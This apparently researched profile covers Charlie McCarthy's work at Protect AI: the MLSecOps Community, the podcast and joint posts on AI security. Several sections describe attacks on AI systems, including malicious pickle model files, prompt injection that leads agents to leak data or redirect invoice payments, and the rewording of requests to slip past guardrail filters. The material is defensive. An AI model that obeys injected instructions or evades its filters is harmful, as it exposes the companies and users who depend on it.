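# Charlie McCarthy, MLSecOps community lead and podcast host at Protect AI

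## McCarthy's career, and the company and field they worked in

Charlie McCarthy is a Seattle consultant who used to lead the MLSecOps Community, a group for people who work on the security of machine learning systems. Protect AI, a startup that sold AI security software, ran the group, with events, a website and a discussion space. From 2023 the company also presented an interview show, the MLSecOps Podcast, and McCarthy was one of its several hosts. Most of the public record of McCarthy comes from that work: they interviewed people in AI security and governance, put their name to some writing, and in March 2025 were one of two contacts on Protect AI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House. (They share a name with Edgar Bergen's ventriloquist's dummy, which doesn't help anyone searching for them.)

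### What MLSecOps means

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of making and running a machine learning system. The term is modeled on DevSecOps. In DevOps, the people who write software share responsibility for releasing and running it, and they automate much of that work so that new versions can go out every day instead of every year. DevSecOps adds security checks to that automated process. For example, a tool scans code when a programmer submits it, so nobody waits for a security team to review the finished product.

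According to the notes to Metacast's *Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025), the podcast's hosts described MLSecOps to Diana Kelley, Protect AI's CSO, as basically DevSecOps with "ML" in place of "Dev". They also checked with her that the term had nothing to do with SecOps, the usual name for watching a company's systems for intruders.

In The Secure Developer's *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, gave the company's reason for using a separate term, MLSecOps, for machine learning. Programmers write ordinary software to meet a set of requirements, and a reviewer can check the code against them. A model gets much of its behaviour from data, so training with the same code on different data produces a different model. A team that reviews only the code therefore misses a good part of what it needs to check.

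Swanson named four areas where this matters. In day-to-day management, a software team worries about changes to code, while a machine learning team also worries about changing conditions, which can bring new threats. Software governance is mostly about rules and terms, while model governance is more about how the model is used and how it affects people. Software auditors can use version control, which records who changed which line. Model auditors need to know what happened to the training data, and Swanson said that much of this knowledge is in the head of whoever built the model.

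The remaining and most concrete difference is in how people do the development. A data scientist opens a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes runnable code with its results) on a live system connected to very sensitive data, installs open-source packages from the internet, and starts experimenting, all before submitting any code. A security check that waits for submitted code will therefore run too late, or never.

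Swanson overstated the contrast. Swanson said deployed software probably won't fail if its requirements stay the same, but people keep finding security holes in old software that nobody has touched. Swanson also described machine learning as constantly learning, but most deployed models don't learn from each question a user asks. Their internal numbers stay fixed until someone retrains them, while the incoming data drifts away from what they learned. On audit, the show's host, Guy Podjarny, added that immature practices are typical of any new technology. Some of the gap between the two fields should therefore close with time, but the dependence on data and the habit of experimenting on live systems look more likely to last.

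Swanson divided MLSecOps into five areas:

- Supply chain vulnerabilities, meaning flaws or sabotage in the AI supply chain: the outside models, data and code libraries from which an organisation builds its AI systems. Swanson considered this one of the riskiest areas, because most teams build on other people's work.
- Model provenance, a record of what went into a model and where each part came from. Swanson compared it to a recipe with its ingredients, and called the written form a machine learning bill of materials.
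- Governance, risk and compliance. This takes in AI governance, the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how it buys, builds and uses AI, along with whatever the law requires.
- Trusted AI, which covers fairness, ethics and bias.
- Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on the model itself. One standard example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier misidentify what is in it.

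This is a broad definition of security. A biased lending model can do harm without an attacker, and many security teams would hand that problem to someone else. The breadth helps explain why a community organised around MLSecOps would be interested in procurement and regulation as well as hacking.

The order of the list is also out of date. Swanson put adversarial machine learning last and called it "a little bit more future state". By March 2025, Protect AI was asking the US government for continuous AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system, with permission, by attacking it as an adversary would. One of the company's concerns was prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

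### An example: the model file that runs code

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customer emails. Training one from scratch is expensive, so an engineer downloads one from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The file may well be in the pickle format, Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. Some of these instructions can call functions, which has legitimate uses, but an attacker can add a call to a function that runs a command on the computer. When the engineer loads the model, the command runs with the engineer's permissions and might copy passwords or install a program. The rest of the file then loads as usual, and the model still sorts emails correctly.

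Testing the model's answers won't reveal any of this, and neither will scanning the company's own source code, which contains only an innocent-looking line that opens a file. Companies can defend against this by inspecting the model file before loading it, or by insisting on formats that store only the numbers. Protect AI's *Threat Research* page lists an article on the problem titled "Model Files are Invisible Viruses".

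In the White House submission, Protect AI reported that its own researchers and others had identified thousands of models on Hugging Face with backdoors in the file or in the model's design, and that many could run arbitrary code on loading. This shows what the files could do, but not that thousands of attacks succeeded, and Protect AI sold a product for finding such files. An attack in December 2022 is evidence of the general risk that doesn't depend on the company's count. Someone compromised torchtriton, a package installed automatically with the nightly test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The altered package sent information about the user's system to the attacker, and its victims were people who had installed a standard tool rather than an unfamiliar model from a stranger.

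### Protect AI and its sale

Protect AI started in 2022, had its office in downtown Seattle, and had raised $107 million by March 2025. Swanson founded it with at least two others. Protect AI's *About us* page lists Badar Ahmed as co-founder and chief technology officer, and a press release from Protect AI (2023) names Daryan "D" Dehghanpisheh as co-founder and president. Swanson had already sold two machine learning companies, one to American Express and the other, DataScience.com, to Oracle. Just before Protect AI, he led the worldwide go-to-market team (roughly, sales and marketing) for AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

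Protect AI described its business to the White House as supply chain security, red teaming, and detecting and responding to attacks on running AI systems. The show notes to The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI/ML Security in Retrospect* link to several of its products. Guardian let customers control which models to trust, and Recon automated red teaming for generative AI. LLM Guard was a free, open-source toolkit for securing a language model's inputs and outputs. The company also ran huntr, a bug bounty platform that pays people who find flaws in AI and machine learning software.

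Protect AI made MLSecOps part of its pitch. Its *About us* page has the heading "Leading the transition to MLSecOps", and the software engineer Josh Miles called MLSecOps "a brand new category" in the company's *Employee Spotlight* (2023). A startup that sells into a new category has to persuade customers that the category exists, and free education is a good way to do that. Protect AI offered a free MLSecOps curriculum as well as the community and the podcast. McCarthy's public role was therefore partly marketing, though that doesn't make the material wrong or useless, since a lot of good security education comes from vendors.

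On 28 April 2025 Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large cybersecurity company, announced a definitive agreement to buy Protect AI. The company gave no price in the announcement but said it expected Protect AI's chief executive, founders and employees to join it once the deal closed. The deal closed on 22 July, when Palo Alto Networks (2025) said that Protect AI's technology and staff would become a cornerstone of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform. Swanson became a vice president for that product, and Palo Alto Networks' *Ian Swanson* page now lists his title as vice president for AI security.

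### McCarthy's jobs

There is much less evidence about McCarthy's own career. The only available account that brings the jobs together is *Charlie McCarthy*, a profile on the third-party site Happenstance. Its headline reads as though McCarthy wrote it, but its third-person summary, with tags pointing to web pages, reads more like an automatic digest of search results.

The profile's summary describes McCarthy in the present tense as hosting and producing the podcast, but the headline lists Protect AI among former employers. The headline is probably the better evidence. The profile gives no dates for any of the jobs. It also dates the White House submission to 1 January 2025, but the document itself is dated 15 March.

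McCarthy probably worked at AWS before Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks. McCarthy's headline reads "Ex Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, AWS", and people usually list their most recent employer first. Nothing else is known about McCarthy's time at AWS, including their job title, team and years there.

McCarthy next worked at Protect AI, for which there is good first-hand evidence. Happenstance describes their work there as "program and content roles". As MLSecOps Community Leader, McCarthy introduced the recap of the podcast's first season, and TuneIn's listing for *The MLSecOps Podcast* includes an episode from 7 November 2024 with "Charlie McCarthy from Protect AI" as the interviewer. The later White House submission gives their title as MLSecOps Director. McCarthy stayed until at least mid-March 2025, about six weeks before the sale became public. They had joined by the time of the first-season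 recap, but the exact month is unknown.

Happenstance is again the source for McCarthy's move to Palo Alto Networks, and lists "program lead roles" there. This fits with what the company said about taking on Protect AI's employees, though the two press releases name only Swanson among those moving. If McCarthy moved with the other employees, the new job began on or soon after 22 July 2025, but that date is only a reasonable guess.

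McCarthy has since left Palo Alto Networks. The only evidence is the "Ex" in their profile headline, and there is no public explanation of when or why they left. The profile dates from April 2026. If McCarthy wrote the headline when they joined the site, and if they moved to Palo Alto Networks when the acquisition closed, they stayed there about nine months at most. They could equally have edited the headline later and stayed longer.

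McCarthy now runs McCarthy Group, which Happenstance describes as a strategic marketing and AI consulting practice in Seattle. It is unrelated to an accounting firm called The McCarthy Group. The practice has a blog on marketing, AI and consulting. It's not clear when McCarthy started the practice, which could overlap with the job at Palo Alto Networks. McCarthy's headline lists "AI Adoption and Business Strategist" and "Creative Consultant" before "AI Security", which suggests that security is now one part of the work for clients, and perhaps not the main part.

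How McCarthy came to AI security is unknown. They don't appear to have told the story in any published interview, and on the podcast their job was to ask the questions. Protect AI published question-and-answer profiles of its staff, including Miles, but there doesn't seem to be one of McCarthy.

McCarthy had worked at AWS, as had several other people connected with Protect AI. Swanson came to the startup from there, as did its chief architect, Sean Morgan, according to the speaker biography in MLOps Community's *MLSecOps is Fundamental to Robust AISPM* (2024). Dan Plastina, a former AWS vice president for security, was among its angel investors and advisers. McCarthy may have followed a colleague to Protect AI, but AWS is an enormous employer, and nothing on record shows that McCarthy worked on a team with any of these people, or even held a machine learning or security job at AWS.

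## What the MLSecOps Community and Podcast records show

McCarthy was working at Protect AI by 30 March 2023, the day the company announced the MLSecOps Community. The press release (Protect AI, 2023), which predates the podcast's first-season recap, lists McCarthy, "Program and Community Manager", as the first of two contacts for journalists. It is less clear who came up with the idea for the community. The release includes quotes from two outside researchers, an adviser to the company and Dehghanpisheh, but none from McCarthy.

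### The community

Protect AI presented the community as a place where machine learning engineers, data scientists and security specialists could meet and work on problems together. Anyone interested could join. The community had a website, MLSecOps.com, with learning material, and a Slack group for discussion. It covered the five areas into which Swanson divided MLSecOps. The release called it "the broadest platform" for sharing good practice, although it had opened only that day.

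The description on the MLSecOps Community's Eventbrite page adds policy makers to the audience and puts more weight on teaching. It offers members help with understanding and managing the risks of their AI systems, and access to the views of prominent people in AI security. What remains of the community in public fits this description better. For example, the community's Meetup listing *MLSecOps Ask the Experts* advertises a free live stream in which Diana Kelley would take questions sent in by viewers. That is closer to a webinar than to a group of engineers solving a problem together. Kelley worked for Protect AI, and the stream was for chief information security officers, the sort of people the company sold to.

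Some events were in person. The MLSecOps Community's home page has a photo whose file name suggests a meetup on 5 August 2024. The Slack group's conversations aren't public, and the community doesn't seem to have published a membership count, so an outsider can't tell how big it was or whether most members took an active part.

It's also hard to separate McCarthy's work from the company's. Protect AI launched the community and supplied at least some of the speakers. Happenstance credits McCarthy with leading and growing the community and with organizing its events and live streams. The claim about leading it is well supported, since McCarthy used the title of community lead on air. It's plausible that someone with that job organized events, but the Meetup listing gives the host only as "MLSecOps". There are no numbers to check whether McCarthy grew the community.

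McCarthy's title changed several times:

- "Program and Community Manager" in the press release of March 2023
- "MLSecOps Community Leader" in the Season 1 recap later that year, and again in March 2024
- "MLSecOps Community Manager" in September 2024
- "MLSecOps Director" in the White House submission of March 2025

The switch from "leader" back to "manager" probably wasn't a demotion. McCarthy had been a manager at the launch, and "community leader" may just have been a friendlier way to introduce the same job to listeners. The last change, to director, looks more like a real change of job. By the podcast's episode on the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, the show's episode list gives Madi Vorbrich the title of MLSecOps Community Manager. A year earlier, Vorbrich had been community manager for huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty platform. Most likely, McCarthy moved up to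 director and Vorbrich took over the old job, though Protect AI doesn't seem to have announced either move.

### The podcast from 2023 to 2025

The press release announced weekly podcasts, but the show averaged roughly one episode every two weeks. Its page listed 58 episodes by August 2025, about 29 months after the launch. They came out unevenly, with none between 28 November 2023 and 6 February 2024 and then five in February alone, according to the dated notes on TuneIn.

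The first season's guests included people who had helped to launch the community. Of the two outside researchers in the press release, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, was the guest on the second episode, and Christina Liaghati of MITRE, a non-profit that supports US government cybersecurity, was the guest on the fifth. Season 1 closed in 2023 with a two-part recap. Season 2 ran to 16 episodes and ended on 6 September 2024, and Season 3 began twelve days later with McCarthy as host. If every episode belongs to a season, the totals imply 20 episodes in the first season and 22 in the third.

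The show continued after the company's sale was announced in April 2025, but it appears to have stopped around the time the deal closed that July. Eight more episodes followed the RSA Conference preview, the last of them a roundup called *Season 3 Finale*. Apple still listed 58 episodes in March 2026, the same number as in August 2025, and gave the show's active years as 2023 to 2025. The thanks in the notes to *Season 2 Finale* end with "Stay tuned for Season 3!", but the notes to *Season 3 Finale* don't mention a fourth season. There is no public explanation, and Palo Alto Networks may have planned to continue the show and then dropped the idea, or may never have wanted it.

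### McCarthy's episodes

These are the episodes that can be tied to McCarthy by name.

| Date | Guest | McCarthy's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None (Season 1 recap, part 1) | Gave the introduction, as MLSecOps Community Leader |
| 13 March 2024 | Dan McInerney, Marcello Salvati and Madison (Madi) Vorbrich, of huntr | Host, as MLSecOps community leader |
| 18 September 2024 | Sander Schulhoff, Learn Prompting | Host, as MLSecOps Community Manager |
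| 7 November 2024 | Cari Miller, AI Procurement Lab | Host |
| February 2025 | Chris McClean | Host |
| 2025 | Rob Linger, Leidos | Host, with Jessica Souder |
| 2025 | Rico Komenda and Javan Rasokat | Host |

Seven episodes out of 58 is a small share, and one of the seven is only an introduction of less than two minutes to a set of clips. The true number could well be higher, because the published notes often leave out the host. The huntr episode is an example. Its notes on TuneIn list the three guests and nobody else, and McCarthy turns up only in the transcript, The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Threat Research*. (A clip of McCarthy from that episode is also in the Season 2 finale, which the table leaves out because it's the same recording.)

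A count of the episodes McCarthy hosted is most likely to miss early ones. The notes to the first two episodes of The MLSecOps Podcast, *A Closer Look at "Securing AIML Systems in the Age of ..."* and *Just How Practical Are Data Poisoning Attacks?*, list no host. In the notes to the fifth, *MITRE ATLAS*, Chris King, Protect AI's head of product, "guest-hosts with regular co-host D Dehghanpisheh this week". This wording suggests that Dehghanpisheh had a regular partner who was away. McCarthy, who managed the community, is an obvious candidate, but so are several colleagues, and these notes don't identify the partner.

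The records are clearer for Season 2, in which McCarthy had a minor role. Of its 15 episodes, not counting the finale, McCarthy hosted the one about huntr, other people hosted 12, and the notes for two don't name a host. Dehghanpisheh hosted several of those 12, sometimes with Badar Ahmed, Protect AI's chief technology officer, or with McInerney, its lead threat researcher. Kelley, King, and Neal Swaelens, who worked on business development in Europe, hosted others. The subject seems to have determined who hosted at least some episodes. For instance, the threat researchers McInerney and Salvati were the Protect AI people in the studio when Dropbox's Adrian Wood discussed attacking machine learning systems.

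In Season 3 McCarthy hosted at least five of the 21 episodes before the finale, so they were on air more as time went on. Kelley, Vorbrich and the machine learning scientist Mehrin Kiani also hosted that season. McCarthy's Happenstance profile describes them as the podcast's producer as well as a host. If that's right, they may have worked on many episodes in which they never speak, and the table would understate their part in the show. But the episode notes don't include production credits, so the profile is the only evidence that McCarthy was a producer.

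### Who paid for it, and whether that matters

Protect AI paid for the podcast, its employees hosted nearly all of it, and the notes to almost every episode end with a list of the company's products and free tools. The company was fairly open about the purpose in its launch release, which described Protect AI as ready to "define and lead a new market segment" called MLSecOps. Dan Plastina, the adviser, said the site would help "customers" plan.

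The product lists are a poor guide to what is in an episode. On TuneIn, the notes to the Season 2 finale advertise Radar, a Protect AI product for managing AI risk, but the notes to the same episode on the podcast's own site list Guardian and Recon instead. Somebody evidently changed the list when the company had different products to sell.

Protect AI's products do come up in the conversations. In a clip from the same finale, guest Nick James of WhitegloveAI recommends building security checks into the development process and adds that he believes Protect AI has features for this. King, the host, then mentions ModelScan, the company's free tool for finding malicious code in model files. This is mild promotion, but ModelScan addresses a real problem.

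Other episodes work less well as sales pitches. In one, two Booz Allen Hamilton researchers discussed their paper "You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks", an awkward title for a company that sells protection against attacks on AI. In another, William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits complained about people who file worthless vulnerability reports, including one about code that, as far as its maintainer could tell, nobody had ever used. McInerney, who sorts incoming reports for huntr, replied that he saw a lot of these himself. Protect AI would probably have cut that exchange if it had wanted only good publicity for huntr, its bug bounty platform.

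The show also attracted people with no obvious reason to help Protect AI sell software. Martin Stanley, a branch chief at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was a guest and later returned as a guest host for The MLSecOps Podcast's *Securing AI*. Stanley praised the podcast and Protect AI's "outreach" on air, which was good publicity for the company. But two other remarks were little help in selling a new product category. Stanley said that CISA considers AI to be software, and Kaleb Walton, a security architect at the credit-scoring company FICO, advised getting ordinary software and infrastructure security in place before adding anything specific to AI.

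So sponsorship doesn't seem to have stopped guests from saying inconvenient things. It probably had more influence on which subjects and speakers got a whole episode. In the RSA Conference preview, for example, Vorbrich interviewed Dehghanpisheh about sessions and "booth events", so both speakers were from Protect AI. Independent editors might have made room for a rival vendor, or for a customer who had bought AI security tools and found them useless. The finished episodes don't show whether anyone at Protect AI considered doing so.

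The huntr episode is the most promotional one McCarthy hosted. It is half an hour about a Protect AI platform, with three Protect AI employees as guests. McCarthy told listeners near the start that all three worked for the company. The guests didn't always stick to promotion. McInerney said that an ordinary penetration test of the engineers' network would probably do more good than testing the model itself. At the end McCarthy gave listeners a "call to action" to try "Between Two Vulns", a shorter show with McInerney and Salvati about flaws that huntr's members had found.

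## What McCarthy has said and written about AI security and governance

The public record contains few of McCarthy's own opinions. McCarthy mostly asked questions on The MLSecOps Podcast, and the writing under their name is either joint work or a company document. The podcast's March 2024 episode about huntr is the fullest example of how they worked.

### The huntr interview

McCarthy began by asking the three guests why anyone should care about machine learning security. McCarthy later asked what joining huntr would look like for "someone like me or a business leader" who had never hunted for bugs. McCarthy described the audience as ranging from threat researchers to executives and data scientists, so it made sense to ask specialists for plain answers.

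McCarthy's most useful question to the guests was which risks are practical. McCarthy prefaced it by saying that employees had started using AI tools, sometimes without their employer knowing, and that earlier episodes had often discussed whether a given flaw was worth an organization's attention.

Marcello Salvati picked attacks on the supply chain because a company can keep an inventory of its software and restrict what leaves its network, but it can't control what happened to a component before it arrived. Dan McInerney said that customers usually asked first about adding a language model, and that prompt injection got most of the attention because it was new. He thought this was the wrong worry, saying "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM".

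McInerney reasoned that a company has to put an API in front of a model before anyone can use it. Attackers would target this interface, through which other programs send the model requests, using skills they already had from attacking websites. Salvati had found a flaw in FastAPI, a popular tool for building APIs, that could knock a service offline. McInerney added that the bug bounty program for ChatGPT didn't accept reports of prompt injection.

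Salvati also said that 99% of what was on huntr was traditional web and network software. That is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as McInerney explained a moment later, huntr offered no bounties on models themselves, so it would mostly find flaws in software.

Still, some of these ordinary flaws had a cause specific to machine learning. A typical website might let people upload a picture, which it stores somewhere safe, while a machine learning application may accept huge training data files from anywhere in the world and then process them. So McInerney told new bug hunters that file uploads and downloads were a likely place to find flaws.

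McCarthy said that machine learning developers and security experts don't know enough about each other's work. McInerney had just said that many machine learning engineers study statistics or machine learning and stay in that field, while people in ordinary software often move between development, system administration and security. McCarthy linked this to earlier episodes about building a joint team, and asked who should close the gap. McInerney suggested giving engineers a week to install whatever they needed, then having penetration testers attack the result before anyone decided what to keep.

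McCarthy also said that using AI carries different risks from building it. An insurer whose staff paste claims into a chatbot needs rules about data and a list of approved tools, while an insurer that trains its own fraud model also has to check the packages and model files that go into it. Agents have since made this distinction less clear, because an employee who connects one to a mailbox and a payment system is in effect building an AI system.

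McCarthy rarely pushed back. Early on, Salvati predicted that people would connect AI to things like surgery robots within five or six years, and McCarthy joked that they would probably want to "run a scan or two first". When the guests played down prompt injection a few minutes later, nobody used Salvati's prediction to make the obvious objection that fooling a model matters much more if the model controls something.

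At the end, McCarthy asked each guest for one call to action. Madison Vorbrich encouraged nervous beginners to join in and ask for help. Salvati told machine learning engineers to talk to their security colleagues and perhaps take a secure coding class. McInerney suggested that security chiefs follow huntr's public list of flaws to see whether tools they used appeared repeatedly.

### What agents changed

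The guests' ranking was reasonable for 2024, when a typical company chatbot could do little except produce text. An AI agent can also read email, search databases and operate other software, so an instruction hidden in a web page or message can make it act.

McCarthy expressed this newer view about a year later in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a Protect AI post written with Diana Kelley. The post describes an attacker using prompt injection to make an agent send API requests that look legitimate but carry confidential data out of the company. The API matters, as McInerney said, but an attacker can now reach it through the model.

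The podcast's coverage moved in the same direction. In 2025, McInerney and Salvati discussed indirect data leaks and misconceptions about prompt injection with security consultant Gavin Klondike. According to The MLSecOps Podcast's episode list, a second part with him covered attacks on agents and recommended "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access its task requires.

By 2026 this was common advice. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes responses to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. The most frequent requests included least privilege, a separate identity and limited credentials for each agent, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and human oversight that increases with the risk. Kelley and McCarthy had recommended several of these in April 2025. A good reason to favor these measures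 is that they can limit the damage even after an attacker has fooled the model, though agreement among respondents doesn't prove that they work. The 2024 advice about supply chains is still just as relevant, since agents are also built from outside models and packages.

### Sander Schulhoff and the argument over guardrails

McCarthy's guest on The MLSecOps Podcast in September 2024 was Sander Schulhoff, who studies how people fool models. According to the notes for the episode, *Generative AI Prompt Hacking and Its Impact on AI Security & Safety*, the conversation covered prompting techniques, Schulhoff's teaching site and HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to get language models to break their instructions. The notes present such contests as a way to improve security. That's plausible, because a contest shows developers what many inventive people will try before criminals have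 a reason to try it.

Schulhoff later became much more critical of companies that sell AI security. Schulhoff thinks the guardrails companies buy, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs, don't work, according to the summary of Lenny's Podcast's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, from late 2025 or later. The page also links to Schulhoff's essay "The AI Security Industry is Bullshit". Protect AI was part of that industry, and the notes to McCarthy's interview with Schulhoff advertise LLM Guard, its free toolkit for screening a model's inputs and outputs.

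A filter's basic weakness is that an attacker can keep rewording a request. Even if the filter stops 99 attempts in 100, a patient attacker may still get through. A company that trusts the filter may also have given its agent more access than it otherwise would.

A vendor could reply that nobody should rely on a filter alone. Kelley and McCarthy had already argued something similar in Protect AI's *The Evolution of AI Security* (2025), which recommends overlapping controls so that a system holds up when one fails. This is a decent answer if the controls fail for different reasons. Two filters that judge a message's wording may well miss the same attack, but a payment limit still applies however persuasive the message was.

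The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. According to the summary of Schulhoff's interview, Schulhoff recommends combining traditional cybersecurity with knowledge of AI, which Kelley and McCarthy also wanted. They mainly disagree about whether filters are worth buying. Schulhoff also has a commercial interest, since the page advertises a course on AI red teaming and security. Schulhoff thought serious harm had been rare only because agents weren't yet capable of much. Agents are far more capable now, which strengthens the case for strictly limiting their access.

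### The posts with Diana Kelley

Protect AI's blog lists five posts by Kelley and McCarthy (2025), published between 26 March and 22 April. They are the clearest example of an argument about AI security published under McCarthy's name, though nothing in them shows which parts McCarthy wrote.

The series applies Secure by Design, a framework from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, to AI. Its three principles are that companies should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about how their products work and what could go wrong, and make security a concern of senior leaders. The first post recommends that companies keep records of training data and of where their models came from. Its most pointed recommendation is that AI security staff have real authority over product spending. McInerney had told McCarthy that firms skip security testing partly because slower companies lose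 the market to rivals, and staff who can only give advice are unlikely to change that.

The post on agents divides defenses for them into five layers: data, the model, the logic behind the agent's decisions, its connections to other software, and the actions it takes. For example, a company might use an agent to pay invoices, and someone might send an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. A check on incoming text might catch the instructions. If it doesn't, permissions that limit the agent to paying approved suppliers might block the payment. Larger payments could require a person's approval, and a log of the agent's actions would help the company find out what happened and reverse it.

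Some of the risks the post describes don't involve an attacker. In its main example, a bank's AI mistakes a customer's routine international payments for suspicious transfers. Other connected systems act on the mistake, and the bank freezes the customer's accounts and blocks a $10 million transaction. The example is good, but the explanation is imprecise because it describes one system's error as becoming "training data" for the next system's processing. Normally the error would be input, and the second system would act on it without learning from it.

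The fourth post, "Tools and Technologies for Secure by Design AI Systems", came out on 16 April 2025. Happenstance lists it among McCarthy's writing, and the joint byline appears on the blog. Palo Alto Networks published a version on 9 December 2025 that is credited to Sethi and Clark (2025), without Kelley's or McCarthy's byline. This version covers the same subjects as Happenstance's summary of the April post and is about as long, so it's probably much the same text, but its exact wording can't safely be credited to McCarthy.

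Palo Alto Networks' *Tools and Technologies for Secure by Design AI Systems* (2025) argues that companies need security tools made for AI, because conventional ones are designed for software that behaves predictably, while AI systems can give different answers to the same question. It recommends that companies first find out which models they have, including any that staff use without permission. They can then scan the models, test them under attack, and monitor them in use.

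The case for special tools is strongest on access control. Many companies let a chatbot search internal documents. To search by meaning, the system stores short passages from those documents as numbers. The company's file server may let only the personnel department open a salary spreadsheet, but if that restriction doesn't carry over to the stored passages, anyone who asks the chatbot the right question might get the salaries.

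The post also recommends signing model files. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Customers can then use the maker's public key to check that the file still matches the signed hash. This reveals tampering after signing, but a careless or malicious maker can also sign an unsafe model, so customers still need to scan it.

Some other claims go too far:

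- The post calls for AI-powered testing because "only AI can efficiently probe" the huge range of a model's possible outputs. Automation certainly helps with scale, but Schulhoff's contests depended on people finding attacks.
- It suggests that a policy tool could prevent discrimination in hiring by blocking outputs that show statistical bias. Bias of this kind usually shows up across many decisions, so a tool that looks at one rejected applicant at a time can easily miss it.
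- It wants systems to contain threats automatically, without waiting for a person. Sometimes that's right, but the bank in the earlier post did its damage by automatically freezing accounts.

The series ends with a case study, Protect AI's *Secure by Design for AI* (2025), about an unnamed healthcare diagnostics company with more than 2,000 patient centers. The company inventoried its models, monitored their inputs and outputs, ran automated attacks against them and prepared to roll back any compromised ones. According to the post, this led to regulatory compliance, faster innovation and a significant reduction in risk. The post doesn't report how many flaws the testing found or how anyone measured the reduction, so the case shows what a company might do but is poor evidence of how well it works. The post also concludes that traditional tools are insufficient, a conclusion in which Protect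 AI had a commercial interest because it sold specialized ones.

### The governance interviews

McCarthy's distinction between using AI and building it also helps in understanding their two main interviews on governance. Cari Miller discussed how organizations buy AI, and Chris McClean discussed governing it from design onward.

Miller worked with the AI Procurement Lab and with ForHumanity, a nonprofit that develops audit rules for AI. According to the notes to The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Governance Essentials*, Miller and McCarthy discussed a risk management framework for AI purchases and ways to make vendors' products more transparent. Miller stressed that several departments should work together on a purchase, and that the people involved need a basic understanding of AI. Before signing a contract, a buyer can insist on knowing what data a vendor trained its model on, or on a right to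 test the model, but afterwards the vendor has much less reason to agree.

They also discussed M-24-18, a September 2024 memo in which the White House budget office told federal agencies how to buy AI responsibly. In April 2025, five months after the episode, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22, which puts more emphasis on competition and on buying American AI. The new memo still tells agencies to involve staff from different departments and to control how vendors use government data, so Miller's general advice is less outdated than the reference to M-24-18. The notes don't include McCarthy's opinion of the memo.

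McClean led digital ethics at Avanade, a technology consulting firm. The notes to The MLSecOps Podcast's *Implementing Enterprise AI Governance* describe a discussion of how to combine ethics, risk management and security at every stage of an AI system's life. If a bank wants a model to assess loans, the ethical question at the start might be whether the model should make the final decision. During development, staff would check the data for bias and tampering. A single review before launch would miss later changes in who gets rejected, so someone would need to watch for them while the model is in use and have the authority to switch it off.

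McCarthy also co-hosted *Securing AI for Government*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, with Jessica Souder, Protect AI's director of government and defense. They talked to Rob Linger of Leidos, a large government contractor and Protect AI partner, about deploying secure AI systems in government.

### The White House submission

Souder and McCarthy were also the two contacts on Protect AI's March 2025 response to the White House, *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Happenstance credits McCarthy with contributing to it. That's likely, since a contact should be able to answer questions about the document, but it is signed "The Protect AI Team" and the arguments are the company's.

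The submission covers supply chain sabotage, attacks on financial AI, malicious model files, military systems and incident investigation. It recommends routine model scanning, continuous red teaming and monitoring of systems in use, all of which Protect AI sold. For the military, it recommends software that automatically blocks any model that fails a security check, with the final decision left to people.

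In the section on investigations, the company recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter afterwards. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, the model's behavior may not show when it happened or which data was responsible. Investigators could use the logs to trace the bad data, provided that logging began before the attack.

Some of the submission's examples are a poor fit. One is a North Korean campaign that planted malicious Python packages but, according to the submission itself, didn't specifically target AI models. Another is a set of flaws in Microsoft's Azure Health Bot that let attackers reach other customers' resources. Those were flaws in access to a cloud service, much closer to the ordinary problems McInerney had described to McCarthy than to an attack on a model. The submission also cites a RAND "study" of algorithmic trading that its own footnote lists as a commentary.

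In the section on investigations, "misalignments" refers to breaches of an organization's policies. McCarthy gives no view of their own on AI alignment or catastrophic risk in the huntr interview, the submission, or the posts on types of attack, agents and healthcare.
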